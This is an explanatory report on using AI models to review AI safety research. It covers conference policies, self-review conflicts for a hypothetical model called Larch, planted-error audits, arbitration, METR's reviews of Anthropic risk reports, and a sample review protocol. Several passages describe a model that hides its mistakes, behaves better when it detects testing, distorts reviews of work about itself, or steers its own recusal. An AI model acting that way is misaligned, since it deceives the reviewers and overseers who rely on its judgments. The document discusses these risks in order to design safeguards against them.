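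At least one US agency, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), has reportedly gone further. It decided to let LLMs read proposals in a single programme, IGoR, and told applicants about it, according to *ARPA-H Will Let LLMs Read Your IGoR Proposal* by Granted AI, a company with a commercial interest in grant applications. Granted AI considers IGoR a natural choice because the programme is about AI-enabled research and its applicants are likely to be comfortable with the technology. Because of its subject, a model that was too optimistic about what AI can do would also cause more trouble there than in most programmes.

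### When the model is the subject

A complete ban prevents a model from reviewing research about itself, provided reviewers obey it. ICML's permissive policy does so only partly. A reviewer with a paper about Larch, the imaginary model from earlier, could not ask Larch whether the paper's test for hidden mistakes was adequate. But the reviewer could ask Larch to explain how the test worked, and an explanation that left out a weakness might mislead the reviewer just as a biased judgment would. ICML's conditions for which LLMs reviewers may use cover privacy but not the model's relation to the paper.

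Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules don't fill this gap, because they concern people. NeurIPS hides a paper from reviewers who shared an institution with one of its authors in the last three years. It also excludes an author's relatives, doctoral advisers and students, and recent co-authors from reviewing the paper. A Larch that had designed half of a paper's experiments would not count as a co-author, because NeurIPS does not accept LLMs as authors.

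NeurIPS also forbids reviewers to pass a paper to a colleague for help without an official invitation, partly because the conference can't check that person for conflicts. The same reasoning would apply to an LLM, because the conference has no list of which models helped with a paper or which ones the paper is about.

The closest thing to a relevant rule is in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, which requires authors to disclose financial conflicts, such as industry funding for work that evaluates or promotes the funder's product. If the company that makes Larch paid for a study of Larch's safety, the authors would have to disclose that. By default, only the program chairs and the integrity chair see this information, so a reviewer could give the paper to Larch without knowing who had paid for it. A university team that studied Larch without the company's money would have nothing to disclose, although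 Larch would be just as poorly placed to judge the result.

To spot the problem, a conference would need to know which model the paper is about and which model the reviewer used. The first is normally clear from the paper. ICLR's new form, where reviewers have to report their exchanges with an LLM, could help with the second. A senior area chair who read those exchanges might notice that a reviewer had used Larch to help review a paper about Larch, but ICLR's policy gives no instructions for that case.

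## Which safeguards would make these reviews more trustworthy?

Reasonable evidence supports testing an AI reviewer with planted errors and having ordinary software check whatever it can. Most other safeguards rest on sensible arguments that nobody has tested on safety papers.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence that it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a model from another family | Shared blind spots, family bias | Indirect | A second company's model reads the paper |
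| Bar a model from judging work about itself | Leniency, deliberate distortion | None yet | Records of which models everyone used |
| Plant known errors to test the reviewer | Trust in a reviewer that approves everything | Good for ordinary errors, none for safety papers | Experts must check the planted errors |
| Check numbers, proofs and citations with software | Slips, invented or misquoted sources | Good but uneven | Small |
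| Publish the model, prompt and full output | Selective quotation | None yet | Authors can tailor papers to the prompt |
| Show the AI report after the human review | Reviewers adopting the model's opinion | None directly | Some duplicated effort |
| Make a named person responsible | Decisions that nobody has checked | Weak | Expert time |

### Choosing a different model

If a paper is about Larch, the imaginary model from earlier, the simplest precaution is to have another company's model review it. This removes any preference for Larch's own family and probably catches some errors that related models would all miss. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, several models together found more errors than the best one alone. But nobody appears to have compared related and unrelated reviewers on safety papers.

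Adding a second model as a reviewer costs very little. Confidentiality is a bigger problem, because a company may not want to give an unpublished report to a rival's model. Unrelated models are also trained on much of the same text, so they could misjudge tests for deception in the same way.

A conference could go further and bar a model from reviewing any work about itself, as it would bar a person with a conflict of interest. *Should AI Learn When to Recuse Itself?* (elmerdata) discusses this idea for an AI that interviews job candidates whose hiring could affect the AI's future use. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the model wants anything, because institutions disqualify people who have a stake in a decision without first working out their private intentions.

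elmerdata still thinks that recusal is not enough. It works for people because conflicts are uneven: one reviewer wrote a paper with the applicant and another did not. Replacing one copy of Larch with another copy changes nothing. Relying on Larch to declare its own conflict would also mean trusting it on exactly the point in doubt, and a model that could choose when to step aside could steer a decision towards a friendlier judge.

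A better method is to define the conflicts in advance and check for them outside the model. The National Science Foundation does this for human reviewers, using categories such as shared institutions and recent co-authorship. A conference could ask authors which models their paper studies and which helped produce it, ask reviewers which model they used, and have software compare the answers. This still depends on reviewers being honest, and ICML's experience gives little reason to expect that.

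It is also hard to say how wide the ban should be. Barring only the version of Larch in the paper would be too narrow, because a newer version may behave the same way. But a paper claiming that all LLMs hide their mistakes would disqualify every AI reviewer. American courts have a "rule of necessity" that lets a case go ahead when every judge has a conflict, but written reasons and a route of appeal then become more important. For a paper about all LLMs, a model could still list possible errors for people to check, but its overall verdict should carry no weight.

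### Testing the reviewer

We can't interpret a favourable review without knowing how often the reviewer approves bad papers. The most direct way to find out is to plant errors in papers, and researchers did this with human reviewers long before LLMs. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) describes a 1998 experiment in which medical reviewers found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% of the reviewers found none. Later training programmes helped only slightly, and the gains did not last beyond six months. An AI reviewer is at least easy to retest with planted errors after every update.

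Small tests give only rough estimates of how often a model catches errors. If a model finds 16 of 20 planted errors, its detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. With 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to 71% to 87%. An expert should confirm that each planted error really is an error, which costs more than running the model.

For safety papers, the most useful errors to plant would be omissions, such as a missing check on the paper's own test. The auditor should also include unaltered papers, to count false alarms, and make the audit look like ordinary work, in case the model reviews more carefully when it recognises that it is being tested. Even a good audit can't measure how well the model finds flaws that nobody thought to plant.

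### Checks that don't need a model's opinion

Software can check some claims without anyone's judgement. Porsdam Mann and colleagues mention the GRIM test, which found impossible averages in about half of the psychology articles it checked. The test works because an average of whole numbers can take only certain values. If 28 people each give a whole-number rating, the average can be 5.18 (145/28) or 5.21 (146/28), but not 5.19.

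The same arithmetic applies to Larch's 200 programming tasks. Each task is 0.5% of the total, so a paper reporting that Larch hid a mistake in 1.3% of them must contain an error or have left some tasks out.

Citations are harder to check. According to the Alignment journal's founders, many tools confirm that a cited work exists, but reliable tools for checking whether it supports the claim are only beginning to appear. One commercial checker read only the cited article's abstract, which often lacks the relevant detail. Downloading the full papers helped Skepthical with astrophysics citations but not with machine-learning ones.

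These checks take few resources to run. They also don't share an LLM's blind spots, unless an LLM writes the code for them. But they can't show whether an experiment was worth doing.

### Who sees what, and when

Porsdam Mann and colleagues also report a suggestion that reviewers who use AI should disclose the model version, the prompts and the date. For company reports, publishing the full review would also help, since Anthropic publishes only a short version of Claude's reviews.

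The review record has to include every attempt, because someone could otherwise repeat the review and publish only an approval. If a model approves a weak report 30% of the time, independently on each attempt, ten attempts have a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of producing at least one approval.

AAAI kept its prompts secret. A conference could instead publish its prompts after the decisions and use different ones the following year. Authors would still learn something about what the organisers prefer, but outsiders could test the system.

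Opinions differ on when people should see the AI report. AAAI withheld it from reviewers until they had submitted their own reviews. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* sets out the opposite order. The AI first lists problems without recommending a decision, and the submission's authors write a short response without changing their paper. Human reviewers then receive the paper, the AI's assessment and the response together.

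If the AI review comes first, authors can correct a false objection before it misleads a human reviewer, and experts can spend less time on mechanical checks. But a reviewer who starts with the AI's list may not look for anything missing from it. No trial appears to have compared the two orders. For a paper about a model's own deception, the human review should probably come first, because the biggest worry is what the model leaves out. Reviewers could also score the paper before and after reading the AI review, so the conference could measure the review's influence.

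Nearly everyone agrees that a person should make the final decision. elmerdata wants a named person who can be asked to justify it. That makes it clear whom to blame, but a tired area chair can still sign whatever the model wrote. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) proposes a human jury that checks an AI committee. Jurors would earn rewards for evidence that survives an independent check, not for agreeing with the AI, which would give them a reason to look for its mistakes. The proposal is untested, and somebody would still have to find experts to judge the evidence.

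### The Alignment journal's plans

The Alignment journal plans to use several of these safeguards for safety research. Its latest announcement introduces eight senior editors, who have authority over scholarly decisions and usually recruit another editor to handle each paper. The announcement doesn't mention any AI review tool already in use, so the AI plans in the table come from earlier posts by the journal's founders.

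| Plan | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Review of invited papers, with human editors deciding | Started |
| Submissions open to everyone | Planned for October, but no public confirmation appears to exist |
| LLM suggestions for suitable reviewers | Being tried out |
| AI desk checks that an editor can verify | In development |
| AI reports released after the human ones | Planned |
| Free use of LLMs, with disclosure by reviewers | Tentative policy |
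| AI feedback on draft reviews, AI arbitration | Ideas for later |

In the desk checks, the founders want the AI to quote a paragraph or two, point out what is wrong and leave the editor confident that the criticism is right. The problem could be a mathematical mistake, a factual error or a standard counterargument that the authors ignored. At first only the editor would see the results.

If the checks prove accurate, the journal may send flagged papers straight back to their authors, who could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any valid problems. This would save editors time but make authors deal with the false alarms. The founders accept that this practice is justified only if the flagged problems are consistently real and important.

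The Alignment journal may buy the later AI report from a specialised service such as Refine, which costs about $30 to $50 per paper and takes about half an hour. The journal hopes to pay human reviewers much more. Under one tentative scheme, a standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrives within three weeks, and an excellent one would earn more. The founders concede that withholding the AI report until reviewers have filed their own could waste time if the AI raises something the reviewer would have wanted to discuss.

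Reviewers could otherwise use LLMs however they liked, but they would have to disclose it by ticking a box, and everyone in the discussion could see their answer. They would also be responsible for any false claims they repeated from an LLM. This is easier to follow than ICML's rules, and honest reviewers would have less to hide. However, if the box recorded only whether someone used an LLM, nobody could tell from it that a reviewer had asked a model, such as Larch, about a paper on that same model. Asking for the model's name as well would take almost no extra effort.

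The journal expects few papers, so it can also experiment more carefully than a large conference, and its editors could check every AI comment by hand. But it will cover only part of safety research. It normally rejects evaluations of a model's behaviour that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance, although it welcomes rigorous studies of misbehaviour in leading AI systems. A paper that only reports that Larch hid two mistakes in 200 tasks might be rejected before review.

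### Arguing before an AI

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Xiaoli Xu proposed a larger change in 2025, under the name DOGE. In ordinary peer review, authors and reviewers try to convince each other, often without success. Under this proposal, both would try to convince an AI arbitrator. As the Alignment journal's founders explain, it ranks four tasks from hardest to easiest:

1. Writing a paper.
2. Reviewing a paper.
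3. Checking somebody else's review.
4. Judging a dispute after both sides have presented their arguments.

Allen-Zhu and Xu argued that the leading models of early 2025 could already do the last task reliably and were getting close to the third. Their experiments used only one paper, which ICLR had rejected. That is very little evidence, although models have improved a lot since then.

Judging a dispute may be easier than reviewing a paper because somebody else has already found the problem. For example, Liu and Shah's prompt includes a false claim about how many comparisons it takes to search a sorted list. A reviewer has to suspect the claim and think of binary search, while an arbitrator only has to count the steps in the search the reviewer describes. Both sides can also point to the relevant pages, so the arbitrator doesn't have to decide which parts of a long paper matter.

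The founders compare this with a result from complexity theory. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly once somebody supplies them. If the checker can also make random choices and question the supplier over several rounds, it can verify answers to every problem in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is larger. But this result assumes that the checker follows its instructions exactly. An LLM isn't guaranteed to do so, and a confident but false reply may persuade it.

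An arbitrator can also share the authors' blind spots. If Larch helped to design the traps in a study and then judges a complaint that they are too easy, it may accept the authors' defence for the same reason that it accepted the traps. Using an unrelated model reduces this risk. An editor can also read the arguments and overrule the arbitrator, which is practical for a small journal but much harder for a conference with 20,000 papers.

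Arbitration can't catch errors that no reviewer raises. If reviewers raise a certain flaw 30% of the time and the arbitrator upholds 90% of valid objections, the process catches the flaw only 27% of the time. Even a perfect arbitrator would catch it only 30% of the time. The founders also expect arbitration to work better for factual disputes than for disputes about a paper's importance, which often depend on taste that people find hard to explain.

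### Outside reviewers for company reports

Journals and conferences rarely review system cards or similar reports, so companies have to invite outside reviewers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and had very different levels of access for each.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

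METR saw much more for the section on AI that automates AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic on this single subject, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data.

The extra access made a difference. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of danger.

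METR could also compare the public report with the private one. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the best estimate just below two but called a higher figure plausible. Readers of only the public report could not have noticed this difference in confidence.

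Readers still have to take much of METR's work on trust because they can't check reasoning that depends on redacted evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to reveal that they depended on redacted material, which is much better than silent editing.

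METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to AI models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. If those models were Claude, as seems likely, even this outside review depended partly on Anthropic's own models. That matters less for calculations, which people can repeat, than it would for a judgement about whether Claude is safe.

Outside reviewers may get better access to AI companies' internal systems. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and it gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to a Japanese newspaper article (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). A company without a veto may still be able to redact details.

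Other companies have promised outside checks too. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. The promise implements a White House accord from September. The auditors are to assess whether each company's safety controls work, and a committee of the company's board should receive their reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

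These audits could uncover serious problems, but they differ from reviewing a system card. An auditor might confirm that a company monitors its models as promised without checking whether its published tests for deception are any good. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are also voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. It is unclear how much of the findings the public will see, or whether the auditors may use a company's own models to do the work.

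### A protocol for one paper

Suppose a university team submits a paper on Larch to a small journal. Larch hid a mistake in 2 of 200 programming tasks, and the team concludes that the habit is rare. The journal could combine the safeguards like this:

1. The authors declare that the paper is about Larch and that an older Larch helped to design the tasks. They supply the tasks, the scoring code and all 200 transcripts.
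2. The editor rules out the whole Larch family as reviewers and chooses Cedar, an imaginary model from another company. The human reviewers agree not to consult Larch and to name any other model they use.
3. Software reruns the scoring code, recalculates the percentages and confirms that the cited papers exist. It also works out the uncertainty: with 2 cases in 200, the true rate on similar tasks could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. An assistant editor checks that the most important citations support the authors' claims.
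4. The assistant tests Cedar on other safety papers, some with planted errors. In ten of them, the assistant has deleted the evidence that the test can catch a model that hides its mistakes. Cedar asks for this evidence only four times, so the editor will not be reassured if it fails to ask here.
5. The first human reviewer, who has built tests for deception, judges whether the tasks were hard enough. This reviewer also reads 60 of the 198 transcripts in which the authors found nothing hidden, which takes ten hours at ten minutes each. Even if all 60 are clean, as many as eight of the other 138 could plausibly contain a hidden mistake.
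6. The second human reviewer repeats the experiment with new tasks that Larch did not help to design.
7. Both reviewers submit their reports, and the editor then shows them Cedar's. They answer each of its criticisms and record whether any of them changed their recommendation.
8. The first reviewer objects that the authors never tried their test on a model known to hide mistakes. The authors reply that they did, in an appendix. A model from a third company finds the passage and settles that factual point. The editor reads it and sees that the model in question hid its mistakes clumsily.
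9. The editor makes the decision and signs it. If the journal publishes the paper, it also publishes Cedar's version, prompt and complete output.

Under the Alignment journal's tentative scheme, two human reviews of a 20-page paper, delivered within three weeks, would cost $1,200 to $2,200 in total, depending on their quality. That may be too little to pay for reviews if a reviewer also has to repeat the experiment.

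In this case, the editor should probably return the paper. The authors could then train a model to hide its mistakes well and give it the same 200 tasks. If the test usually catches that model, finding only two hidden mistakes from Larch is reassuring. If it doesn't, the result shows only that Larch rarely hides mistakes in ways the test detects.
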